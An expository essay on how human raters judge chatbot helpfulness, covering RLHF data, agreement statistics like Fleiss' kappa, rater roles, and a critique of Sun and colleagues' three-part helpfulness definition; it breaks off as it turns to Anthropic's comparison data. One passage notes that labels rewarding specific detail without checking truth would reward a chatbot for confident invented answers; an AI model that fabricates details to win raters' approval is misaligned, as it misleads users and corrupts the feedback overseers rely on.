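# How people are asked to judge whether a dialogue response is helpful

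## What it means to have people judge whether a reply is helpful

Companies that build chatbots, and researchers who study them, pay people to read a chatbot's replies and say whether they are helpful. Many papers call these raters annotators or labellers. Some are crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and others are contractors whom a company recruits and trains. Researchers use the ratings to compare chatbots, and companies also use them as training data, so a rater's idea of a good reply can affect how a chatbot writes.

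Helpfulness is an abstract quality, or construct, that researchers can't measure directly. They first have to turn it into questions whose answers they can record as data, a step called operationalisation.

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One chatbot replies with a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, and another says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Raters disagreed about which reply was better, and neither side was clearly wrong. The list might help a buyer who knows nothing about jewellery, while someone already in the shop would probably prefer the short answer. If researchers only ask "which is more helpful?" and count votes, the count mostly reflects how many of the raters they happened to hire prefer each kind of reply. To make the result more informative, they need to define beforehand whether a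 helpful reply is thorough, brief, or suited to whoever is likely to be asking.

The necklace example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who searched two large collections of human judgements for pairs of replies on which raters picked different winners. Leaving out pairs that raters saw as near-ties, they found such splits in 39% of one collection and 24% of the other. They then read a sample of the splits and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one per pair. Length played a part in about two fifths of the splits and an ambiguous request in about a fifth. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of the splits in one collection and 24% in the other. So the splits arose mostly because people wanted different things or read the request differently, not because raters were careless.

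### Where the judgements go

The simpler use of these judgments is to compare systems. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, paired replies from 16 language models with human-written replies across 300 dialogues and had 15 raters judge each pair. A model's score in such a test is essentially the share of comparisons it wins.

The other use is training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps:

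1. Raters rank different replies by some criterion.
2. Where several raters judged the same replies, designers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote.
3. Designers train a reward model on the results. This is a second model, which takes a message and a reply and returns a score.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces replies with higher scores.

(Some newer methods train the chatbot on the rankings directly and skip the reward model. They depend on the same human answers.)

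The third step needs some mathematics, because it determines what becomes of a disagreement. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into the probability that a rater prefers reply A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices. In principle, two replies that split raters evenly should get nearly equal scores. But Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they tested gave divisive pairs about as large a score gap as pairs whose ranking raters agreed on, even when the models were trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. If two raters in three liked the long necklace reply, a chatbot trained this way may learn to favor long replies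 as if every rater preferred them.

### Choices in putting the question

In a single rating, a person judges one reply by itself, either as yes or no or on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, they judge which of two replies to the same message is better. Ratings can show that both replies are poor, for example when each scores 2 out of 7, while a comparison may only pick the less bad one. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgements rather than dialogue, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 for 10% of items, and another used them for 81%. Pairwise choices brought individual raters' rankings somewhat closer to the group's, though the ranges for the two methods overlapped considerably.

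In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same replies, then turned the ratings into rankings. In 500 human comparisons, the two formats gave the same result 41% of the time. In another 45% of cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they named opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's pairwise choices with the verdict of three others, giving half credit where only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same half-credit rule to ratings against comparisons gives about 63%, so changing the format may add little to the disagreement that comes from changing the rater.

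The format mattered more when Bansal and colleagues used it to grade systems. They built two reward models, one from ratings and one from pairwise comparisons (both supplied by another AI model to save money), and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate replies. Human raters then judged the picks against a reference system's replies. Under pairwise judging, the reward model built on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one built on ratings by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were similar, at 4.3 and 5 points. Whether one chatbot beats another can therefore depend on which question the raters answered. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of having crowdworkers judge chatbots and found that the best one depended on which chatbots they were comparing.

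Designers also have to choose between asking for one overall score and asking for separate judgments on several dimensions, such as relevance or accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it far less, so a good overall score is weak evidence that a reply is true.

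Asking about accuracy separately helps less than one would hope. Hosking and colleagues included some replies that a model had written for a different request. Such a reply ought to fail on relevance, but its statements are no less true, and the instructions told raters to judge truth in absolute terms. Raters still marked these replies down for factual errors and self-contradiction. They were paying attention, since they scored the mismatched reply below the reply it was paired with more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and that it influences their separate answers.

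According to James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of how researchers measure agreement, the pooled answers of non-experts can be highly reliable on general tasks, while fields such as law often need specialists. New raters vary more than experienced ones, but feedback and worked examples make them more consistent. A drawback of training is that a uniform group of experts may agree closely because its members share a bias. A flat fee per item rewards speed over care, and tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which can raise agreement without making the judgements better.

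### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how often raters give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters them. If most replies are helpful, two raters who said "helpful" nearly every time without reading anything would still agree on most items. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that such habits would produce. For three or more raters and a fixed set of answers, a common choice is Fleiss' kappa:

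$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

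Suppose three raters each judge ten replies as helpful or unhelpful. They all agree that six are helpful and two are unhelpful. They split on the other two, with two raters judging each reply helpful and one judging it unhelpful.

Observed agreement starts from pairs of raters. With $n$ raters, of whom $n_{ij}$ give reply $i$ the answer $j$, the share of pairs in agreement on that reply is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

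For a unanimous reply this is $(3 \times 2)/(3 \times 2) = 1$. For a split reply it is $(2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/(3 \times 2) = 1/3$, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average over the ten replies is

$$\bar{P} = \frac{8 \times 1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.867$$

Chance agreement depends on how often the raters used each answer. Of the 30 judgements, 22 were "helpful" ($6 \times 3 + 2 \times 2$) and 8 were "unhelpful" ($2 \times 3 + 2 \times 1$). Two judgements drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability

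$$P_e = \left(\tfrac{22}{30}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{8}{30}\right)^2 = 0.538 + 0.071 = 0.609$$

And so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.867 - 0.609}{1 - 0.609} = 0.66$$

A widely used scale from 1977 classifies a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, but James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Kappa can also change a lot in a small sample. If one rater switched from "unhelpful" to "helpful" on one reply that all three had rejected, kappa would fall from 0.66 to 0.44. James therefore wants researchers to report a confidence interval along with the score.

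Kappa can also mislead when one answer dominates, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls the kappa paradox. Suppose the raters in the example had instead unanimously called eight replies helpful and split two to one for helpful on the other two. Observed agreement would still be 0.867, but 28 of the 30 judgements would now be "helpful", so chance agreement would rise to 0.876 and kappa would be −0.07. The raters would be no worse at the task, but the set would have too few bad replies to show whether they could tell good from bad.

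Even a high kappa in a large, balanced sample establishes only reliability, which is the consistency of the answers. Validity is whether the answers measure the construct the researchers intended, and raters can be consistently wrong. They can also be consistent within each group while the groups understand the question differently, which survey researchers call a failure of measurement invariance. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on another chance-corrected measure. In a further experiment, the researchers had models answer either cautiously or with great assurance, then checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers had missed many of the factual errors, and they missed more of them in the assured answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not perfectly neutral. Still, agreement rises if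 a confident tone misleads all the raters in the same way.

### Whose definition counts

A question can be valid only if somebody has decided what it should measure. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, say there are two defensible ways to do this. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write a guideline containing their definitions, rules and examples, and raters must apply it. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask raters for their own views and treat the answers as a kind of survey. Neither is better in general. Röttger and colleagues object to data that researchers collect without choosing between the two, because it neither records a range of views in a usable form nor reflects one view consistently.

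In one experiment, three groups of 20 raters labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech, each group under different instructions. The design carries over easily to judging helpfulness.

| What the raters received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
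| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last row suggests that defining "helpful" in a sentence at the top of the screen may not be enough. Raters with a short definition agreed no more than raters who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Only raters with the full guideline agreed more. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

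Suppose a guideline says that the shorter of two correct replies is more helpful, but a rater picks the 356-word necklace reply anyway. In a prescriptive project, either the rater misapplied the guideline or the guideline has a gap (perhaps its writers never thought about people who want help choosing), and the researchers should correct the label or rewrite the guideline. A descriptive project should not have included the guideline, and the rater's choice is the finding. The drawback of the descriptive approach is that researchers can't distinguish a considered preference from a misclick in the data. Kappa can also no longer show how well the raters did their job, though it can show how contested a question is.

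Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that even the descriptive route imposes somebody's definition. The title borrows a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, for whom an empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning, which different groups can rally around because each gives it its own meaning. Their main example is "alignment", though "helpful" is open to the same problem. Everyone can support AI that is aligned with human values until somebody has to say which values, and somebody must, because collecting training data means choosing what to ask and whom to ask.

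Kirk and colleagues separate the choice of which dimensions to ask about from the choice of who defines them, two choices that are often conflated. The dimensions can be broad ("which reply is better?") or specific ("which is more helpful?"). A project can name helpfulness as its target and still leave its meaning entirely to the raters. These raters are often a small, unrepresentative group, such as a few US-based crowdworkers, and their tastes may then be mistaken for what people in general want. Kirk and colleagues think this sort of influence could be more dangerous than an open rule from the company, because people can at least dispute an open rule.

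The argument has limits, and its proponents mention some of them. They quote a 1745 Polish dictionary whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. Some dimensions are just as obvious. People can judge whether a reply is long without a theory of power. Views also converge at the extremes, so nearly everyone will find a reply unhelpful if it ignores the question altogether. The choice of definition matters for cases like the necklace, and there are many such cases.

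Coyne asks a more basic question, which is why a rater's answer should count at all. There are three possible reasons, and they imply different ways to treat a rater who defies the guideline.

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every reply, so they should answer as the designers would. If a rater picks the long necklace reply against the guideline, the designers have no reason to keep that choice.

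When ratings are treated as evidence, raters are assumed to know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive. A rater who departs from the guideline therefore gives the designers a reason to doubt it. They may keep the guideline after weighing that reason, but it would be irrational to ignore the reason.

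On the authority view, raters have a right to decide what counts as helpful because they represent the public, like a "mini-legislature". The designers should then accept the group's decision even when they think it is wrong, and a guideline that dictated the answers would defeat the purpose of asking. Coyne claims this right only for a group that is a random or representative sample, and only if the company consents, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decision. A pool of whoever accepted the task first is not such a sample.

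The roles also call for different staffing and different arithmetic:

| Role of raters | Whom to recruit | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement between raters | Majority answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | Majority answer is defensible |
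| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Not by agreement, since real views differ | Share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement or by the designers' answers | Majority vote as a starting point, subject to argument about fairness |

Coyne points out that helpfulness breaks down into several constructs, such as correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Whether a reply gets a dosage right is a question for people who know about medicine. Coyne thinks the company should largely decide whether its chatbot sounds chatty or formal, because it has a stake in how its product talks to customers. A rater who is asked only "is this helpful?" has to guess whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards, and different raters will guess differently. Coyne suggests that this may partly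 explain why agreement in such projects is often low. No experiment has tested this conjecture yet, though it fits the poor results of the short definition in the hate speech study.

Coyne's remedy is to judge the dimensions separately, with raters and instructions suited to each. That costs more, and if raters let an overall impression affect their separate answers, as Hosking and colleagues suspect, those answers won't fully distinguish the dimensions. Coyne also concedes that the remedy leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other. In the necklace example, someone still has to decide how much completeness is worth 300 extra words.

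## A three-part definition checked against crowdworkers' own criteria

One of the simplest ways to combine raters' judgments on separate dimensions is to call a reply helpful only if it passes on every one. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Helpfulness and Fairness of Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, applied this rule to three dimensions. To check their definition against crowdworkers' own ideas, they asked the workers what makes a reply helpful, showed them the definition, had them apply it, and then asked whether it had left anything out.

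The project began in 2021, and an expanded version, *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, followed in early 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots are less helpful when the question concerns a poorer country. When they asked GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, about akpans, a dessert from Benin, it replied with a question about whether this was a trick, then a plea not to be hurt. For home fries, it produced a usable outline with potatoes, butter, onions and bacon grease. To count helpful replies, the researchers needed a definition that crowdworkers could apply quickly to more than a thousand short exchanges.

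### From eight dimensions to three

They took their starting list from *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020), which surveyed 20 recent papers on conversational chatbots and listed the qualities that human raters had judged. The survey found 21 differently named dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Many were the same quality under another name. Fluency and readability, for instance, both referred to whether the reply was grammatical, and six names meant roughly that the reply fitted what came before it.

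After merging these, Finch and Choi had eight dimensions: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation on to other topics) and overall quality. (Sun and colleagues give the number as nine, but the survey's final list has eight.)

Sun and colleagues cut the list down because they were studying task-oriented systems, which help people do things such as find a restaurant or book a flight. Someone booking a flight has little use for a chatbot that introduces new topics. They kept or wrote three dimensions:

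| Dimension | Definition | Rule of thumb for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and coherent | The reply is on the topic of the exchange so far and follows from it logically | Pass anything that is on topic and makes sense, even a bare "okay" |
| Useful | The reply addresses the user's issue and either completes the task or brings it closer to completion | Pass a reply that finishes the task or asks a clear, specific question central to finishing it |
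| Informative | The reply gives specific, non-generic information, or adds details that make things less vague | Pass a reply that adds new information, or asks for it, in a way specific to this conversation |

The definitions of relevance and informativeness follow Finch and Choi's wording closely. The definition of relevance also overlaps slightly with their consistency dimension, since a reply that directly contradicts earlier turns can count as incoherent. "Useful" is the dimension closest to the everyday meaning of "helpful", and Sun and colleagues largely wrote its definition themselves. It has no direct equivalent in the survey. The nearest is engagingness, which Finch and Choi defined partly as fulfilling the user's goals in the conversation.

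Sun and colleagues had little evidence to guide their cuts. Finch and Choi had tried out their dimensions on 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition in which users rate each conversation from 1 to 5. One of the two researchers rated the same conversations on every dimension. Relevance rose with overall quality, averaging 1.94 in the 36 conversations that this researcher rated worst overall and 3.89 in the 28 that received a 4. Proactivity also rose, from 1.64 to 2.93, but Sun and colleagues dropped it. The ratings couldn't show whether emotional understanding or consistency matters, because the chatbot's replies hardly varied on either.

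Finch and Choi treated these results as preliminary, mainly because the researcher and the users disagreed so much about overall quality. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.13 on the five-point scale and only 0.22 when the scores were reduced to low and high. The researcher rated 56 conversations low, and the users rated 40 low. Finch and Choi suspect that an outsider can't reliably tell how satisfied the person in the conversation was. The same concern applies to Sun and colleagues, who set out to measure helpfulness as people perceive it but used raters who were reading replies to somebody else's request.

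### Applying the definition

Raters first judged, yes or no, whether a reply was relevant and coherent. If it was, they then judged whether it was useful and whether it was informative, again yes or no. A reply that failed any of the three judgments counted as unhelpful.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to reserve conference room 100 for a meeting later in the week, and the reply asks for the day and time. The reply is on topic, so it passes the first step. It's useful because nobody can make the booking without a day and time, and it's informative because it asks for specific information the user hasn't given. The reply is helpful because it passes all three steps.

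In another example, a user wants to buy a red earphone, and the reply is a promise to check and find one. This reply is also on topic, but it is unhelpful because it contains nothing specific and so fails on informativeness. Raters might disagree about whether a promise to look brings the purchase any closer, but that wouldn't change the result.

The relevance test is stricter than the phrase "on topic" may suggest. If a user asks for a comedy and the reply offers thrillers, Sun and colleagues judge the reply irrelevant and incoherent, even though it is still about films.

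Because a reply must pass all three dimensions, the designers don't have to decide how much informativeness makes up for a lack of usefulness, but the resulting label is coarse. A reply that narrowly misses one dimension gets the same label as gibberish, and two replies that pass all three are rated equal however different they are. In the necklace example, a strict rater might fail the short answer for being generic, since it would fit almost any gift, but the definition doesn't penalize the long list for its length.

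Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, found that having raters mark specific behaviours was more suitable for judging separate dimensions than using rating scales or comparing chatbots. This gives some support for asking raters about particular features of a reply instead of asking for scores. The support for this scheme is only partial, though, because "useful" is a broader category than a single behaviour.

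The scheme also has a problem when several raters judge the same reply. Three crowdworkers judged each reply here, and the paper doesn't explain how their answers became one label. Suppose they answered like this:

| | Relevant and coherent | Useful | Informative | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rater B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rater C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
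| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply is helpful if the researchers take a majority on each dimension and then apply the rule, but unhelpful if they apply the rule to each rater's judgments and then take a majority, because two of the three raters found something wrong with it. (Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, since a panel of judges can run into it.) Both methods are defensible, but the second is stricter whenever raters disagree about which fault a reply has, so a study that reports the share of helpful replies needs to state which one it used.

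### When a clarifying question is helpful

Sun and colleagues wanted the conference-room reply to count as helpful even though it leaves the user without a booking. Earlier measures of task-oriented systems tended to cover only the outcome. The entity matching rate, for example, checks whether the system arrived at the right item, such as a particular hotel. A good follow-up question gets no credit on that measure, even if the booking can't go ahead without it.

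Other questions are unhelpful, as in another of the paper's examples, where a user wants some Italian food and the reply asks whether they want Italian food. Like the conference-room reply, this is a short question on the right topic, but the user has already given the answer. In the conference-room example, the user hasn't yet given a day for the meeting. A rater can ask whether the user's answer would supply something the system needs and doesn't have.

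This test doesn't settle every case. When the researchers asked GPT-3 how to make "Frühschoppens", it replied by asking what ingredients they had. The question is specific, and the answer would be new information, so the reply has a good claim to be informative. Whether it's useful depends on whether the question is "central" to the task, and it probably isn't, because a recipe normally tells the cook which ingredients to buy. On the other hand, someone with a half-empty fridge might welcome the question. (A *Frühschoppen* is a German custom of late-morning drinks, and is more an occasion than a dish, so the best reply might have been to point that out.)

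A clarifying question also requires another turn from the user, which the definition doesn't account for. Since raters judged single replies, a chatbot could ask for the day, then the time, then the number of people, and meet the definition each time, even though the user might prefer to be asked for everything at once. Finch and Choi similarly criticize what they call static evaluation, in which raters read an excerpt and judge only the last reply. They say this method can't detect when a chatbot repeats itself or forgets what the user told it earlier.

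Usefulness and informativeness overlap a lot for clarifying questions. The conference-room reply is both useful and informative because it asks for a missing detail, and a rater who finds such a question useful will probably find it informative too. In the instructions, Sun and colleagues describe a highly informative reply as one that pushes the conversation forward, which is close to their definition of useful. Other replies could rate high on one dimension and low on the other. "Your room is booked" could finish a task while telling the user little, and a detailed history of the conference room would be informative but of no use.

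### How the annotation ran

Sun and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only those with more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

1. Candidates studied a tutorial with 24 worked examples covering the three dimensions.
2. They took a quiz in which they judged ten dialogues on all three dimensions. They needed at least 24 of the 30 answers right. The quiz paid $0.10, plus a $1 bonus for passing. The resulting pool had 44 crowdworkers, whom the researchers invited to each round of annotation.
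3. At the start of the annotation task, the researchers asked the crowdworkers for their own criteria for a helpful reply.
4. They presented their definition.
5. They explained the two-step procedure with illustrations and examples.
6. The crowdworkers judged ten dialogues, and three crowdworkers judged each dialogue.
7. The researchers asked whether any dimension was missing, and paid a bonus for good answers.

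The quiz would have kept out people who were guessing. If every question was yes or no, a guesser would get 24 or more right about once in 1,400 attempts. The quiz was a weaker check on each dimension, because a candidate could misjudge usefulness in six of the ten dialogues and still pass by getting everything else right.

Crowdworkers earned $0.50 for a task of ten dialogues. Sun and colleagues describe the work as easy and quick, and state that the pay exceeded the local minimum wage. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, fifty cents pays for just over four minutes, which is at most about 25 seconds per dialogue, less time spent on the instructions and the two open questions. The bonus would have allowed somewhat more. Workers would have had enough time to notice that a reply was off topic, but hardly enough to look anything up.

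The crowdworkers first judged 254 examples from TaskMaster, a collection of conversations between people about things like restaurants, films and flights. TaskMaster contains few bad replies, so the researchers added 1,192 replies that GPT-3 wrote to factual questions: 740 about recipes, 252 about holidays and 200 about landmarks. Of the added replies, 864 (72%) were unhelpful.

Fleiss' kappa was initially 0.61 for relevance and coherence, 0.79 for usefulness and 0.68 for informativeness. Later figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.74, respectively. All six are respectable. Relevance may have scored lowest at first, even though a reply as simple as "okay" could pass, because of the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because nearly all items get the same label. People talking to each other rarely go off topic, so nearly all of their replies would pass.

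This level of agreement is similar to what Röttger and colleagues found among raters with a full guideline. Sun and colleagues gave their raters examples, rules of thumb and a test, so one would expect them to apply the definition consistently. But they could do that without believing it captured what they themselves wanted from a chatbot. The researchers had to rely on the open questions to find out whether it did.

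### Had the raters run out of criteria?

Of the answers to the last question, 94% contained no new dimension. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign of saturation, meaning that more answers would add nothing new, and concluded that their three dimensions covered how the crowdworkers decide whether a reply is helpful.

The idea of saturation comes from the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who proposed in 1967 that researchers stop interviewing once new interviews add nothing to the category they are studying. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) quotes their condition that researchers first go out of their way to find groups who might say something different. Without that search, interviews may stop producing new ideas only because the interviewees are alike.

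The study did not seek out a varied group of crowdworkers. Everyone who answered had a near-perfect approval record on one marketplace and had passed a quiz on the definition. The quiz didn't necessarily exclude people with other ideas of helpfulness, since people can apply a definition they dislike. But everyone learned the same three categories from it before being asked for their own criteria, so even the question at the start of the task didn't record what they thought before seeing the definition. By the last question, they had applied the categories to ten more dialogues.

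The wording of the last question also matters. To answer yes to "Is anything missing?", a crowdworker has to think of a criterion, compare it with three broad definitions, and decide that none of them covers it, whereas "What makes a reply helpful?" requires only the first step. Someone who cares about brevity may reason that a long-winded reply is less useful, and answer that nothing is missing. "Useful" is so close in meaning to "helpful" that it can cover nearly any criterion. A list that includes it will look complete almost regardless of what people want, so the result gives designers little idea of what to tell raters about length or tone.

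The effort people put into their answers also affects how soon a topic seems exhausted. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews, 1,147 interviews in all, in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would be expected to add less than one new item. The median study needed 75 people to reach saturation with full lists, but only 16 when the researchers kept just the first three items on each list. The shorter lists also uncovered less. Ten full lists typically captured at least 95% of the items that a fifth or more of people mentioned, while ten lists of three items captured 53%. Weller and colleagues conclude that a researcher who sees saturation after brief answers can't tell whether the topic is small or the questioning was shallow.

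By Weller and colleagues' numerical test, the crowdworkers' answers would easily count as saturated, since each crowdworker added far less than one new dimension on average. But Weller and colleagues found the test misleading in this situation. For a crowdworker on a fixed fee, "no" is the fastest answer. The bonus was a strength of the design because it countered that incentive, though it only helps if the crowdworker expects the extra money to be worth the extra time.

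Among the topics that Weller and colleagues studied, the characteristics of a good team leader are probably closer to helpfulness than fruits are. Nearly everyone who listed fruits mentioned apples, and 15 people were enough for saturation. When 36 people listed the characteristics of a good team leader, they produced 151 different items, and only a third of them mentioned the most common one, being a good listener. Under the statistical model, saturation required 78 people. The comparison with helpfulness is imperfect because Weller and colleagues merged only duplicates and variants of the same item, while Sun and colleagues used broad dimensions, which saturate sooner because each covers many specific criteria.

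The number of raters is less of a problem than it might seem. If a share $p$ of people would name some missing criterion, and $n$ people answer independently, the chance that at least one of them names it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 44 people, the chance that at least one names a criterion passes 95% once $p$, the share who would name it, reaches about 7%. The study would therefore have been big enough to find any fairly common criterion if crowdworkers had freely reported everything they cared about. But the share who hold a criterion may be much larger than $p$. Suppose a fifth of the crowdworkers value brevity, and only one in ten of those thinks to mention it after a lesson on three other dimensions. Then $p$ is 0.02, and there's a 41% chance that nobody mentions brevity.

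The paper also doesn't report how many answers the 94% is based on. If each of the 44 crowdworkers answered once, the other 6% would be about three people. But the question came at the end of each task, and labelling all 1,446 replies in batches of ten, with three crowdworkers per reply, would take about 440 completed tasks. If they answered every time, the 6% would be around 26 answers, some perhaps from the same person repeating a point. The paper doesn't list what these answers proposed. If they were all different, there would be little to worry about, but if most asked for accuracy, the crowdworkers would have found a gap in the definition.

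The paper reports no analysis of the criteria that crowdworkers gave at the start, though these could have helped with this even after the quiz. Researchers could have had those answers sorted by theme, ideally by people who hadn't seen the definition, and counted how many fell outside the three dimensions. They could also have compared each person's first and last answers. If a crowdworker wrote "friendly" at the start and "nothing missing" at the end, either the definition had persuaded them or they had stopped thinking about friendliness, and researchers could ask a follow-up question to find out which.

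Researchers can report saturation in more detail than a single percentage. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes an approach from earlier work in which researchers analyse interviews in batches of six and, after each batch, report the share of all the study's themes found so far. Readers can then see whether new themes are appearing less often. Even then, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a claim of saturation is a prediction about answers that nobody has collected, and researchers can test it only by collecting more.

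Some evidence suggests that people use criteria beyond these three. Raters in Zhang and colleagues' study often disagreed over length, which none of the three dimensions covers. This doesn't refute Sun and colleagues, because a person may prefer the shorter of two replies and still consider both helpful. Replies about restaurant bookings are short anyway, and three dimensions may cover most of what matters for such simple tasks. The 94% shows that trained crowdworkers found the definition workable and seldom wanted to add to it, but it is weak evidence about the criteria they would have used without it.

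### Specific but false

None of the three dimensions covers whether a reply is true, an omission that goes back to Finch and Choi's survey. They found papers in which raters judged factual correctness, but left it off their final list because it only suits systems meant to convey facts, and they wanted dimensions for chatbots in general. Sun and colleagues then started from that list in a study of factual questions, where correctness would have been relevant.

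One of their landmarks was the Junglinster longwave transmitter, a radio station in Luxembourg. The paper includes replies about it that contradict each other, so at least one must be false. A rater who judges each reply separately may have no reason to fail either, because a false statement can be on topic, answer the question and contain specific details. Invented details may even help a reply pass, because a vague reply would fail on informativeness.

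"Useful" arguably covers truth indirectly, since a false description of a landmark doesn't really address the user's question, but the label then depends on whether the rater recognizes the error. BLENDER, a chatbot from Facebook, described Japan's Itsukushima Shrine as a series of novels. A rater who had never heard of the shrine might find this reply relevant and pleasingly specific. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many errors even when looking for them, and the crowdworkers here had little time and weren't told to look for errors.

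The omission also puts honest replies at a disadvantage. An honest "I don't know" fails because it does nothing for the task and contains no information, while a confident guess may pass. Training a chatbot on labels like these would reward it for guessing. That wasn't the purpose here, but the risk applies to any definition that requires specific information without requiring it to be correct.

Crowdworkers are more likely to notice a mistake about a famous landmark than about an obscure one. In a study of countries, invented answers about less familiar places could therefore go unnoticed more often, and the labels would understate how badly the chatbot served people who asked about those places.

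### The classifier and the gap between countries

Sun and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier, a model that could judge thousands more replies without human help. They worried that many of GPT-3's bad replies were too easy to recognize. Some repeated a word over and over, some repeated the question, and one told the user to ask Rachel. The researchers reviewed 683 unhelpful replies, marked 335 as too crude to learn from, and trained a second model to filter out similar ones. Their removal rules also covered replies in which the chatbot simply admitted that it couldn't help.

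The best classifier scored about 86 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of helpful replies a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a reply helpful. On recipes it scored only 67. A version given only the reply, without the user's question, did nearly as well overall, at 85. On relevance it scored slightly higher than the version given both, 88 against 85, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. Relevance can't be judged properly without the question, so the classifier was probably relying partly on the reply's style. That would have worked well because most of the human replies in the data were helpful and most of GPT-3's weren't.

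Sun and colleagues then ran the classifier on replies to 2,896 new questions, divided equally among four groups of countries ranked by the United Nations' Human Development Index. For recipes, it rated about 18% of GPT-3's replies helpful in each of the two more developed groups, 17% in the medium group and 12% in the least developed. They reported the same pattern for BLENDER, but its recipe averages for the more and less developed halves differed by less than one percentage point.

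The expanded version of the paper also evaluated ChatGPT, using human judgements alongside the classifier's. People rated 73% of its replies about landmarks helpful for the richer half of countries and 72% for the poorer half. For holidays the figures were 37% and 30%, but each half contained only 76 holidays, so the gap is five replies. The classifier rated a larger share of replies helpful than people did in every group, and its holiday gap was nearly twice as large, at 12 points.

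## Anthropic's comparisons, which left helpfulness to the rater

Sun and colleagues taught crowdworkers a definition of helpfulness and tested them on it before using their judgements. Around the same time, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, mostly left the definition to its crowdworkers, who chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used this method to compare models and collected about 6,000 comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used it for training and collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone. Anthropic published the helpfulness data, and some of the researchers who have since studied it wanted to find out which features of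 a reply the crowdworkers favored.

### What the crowdworkers did

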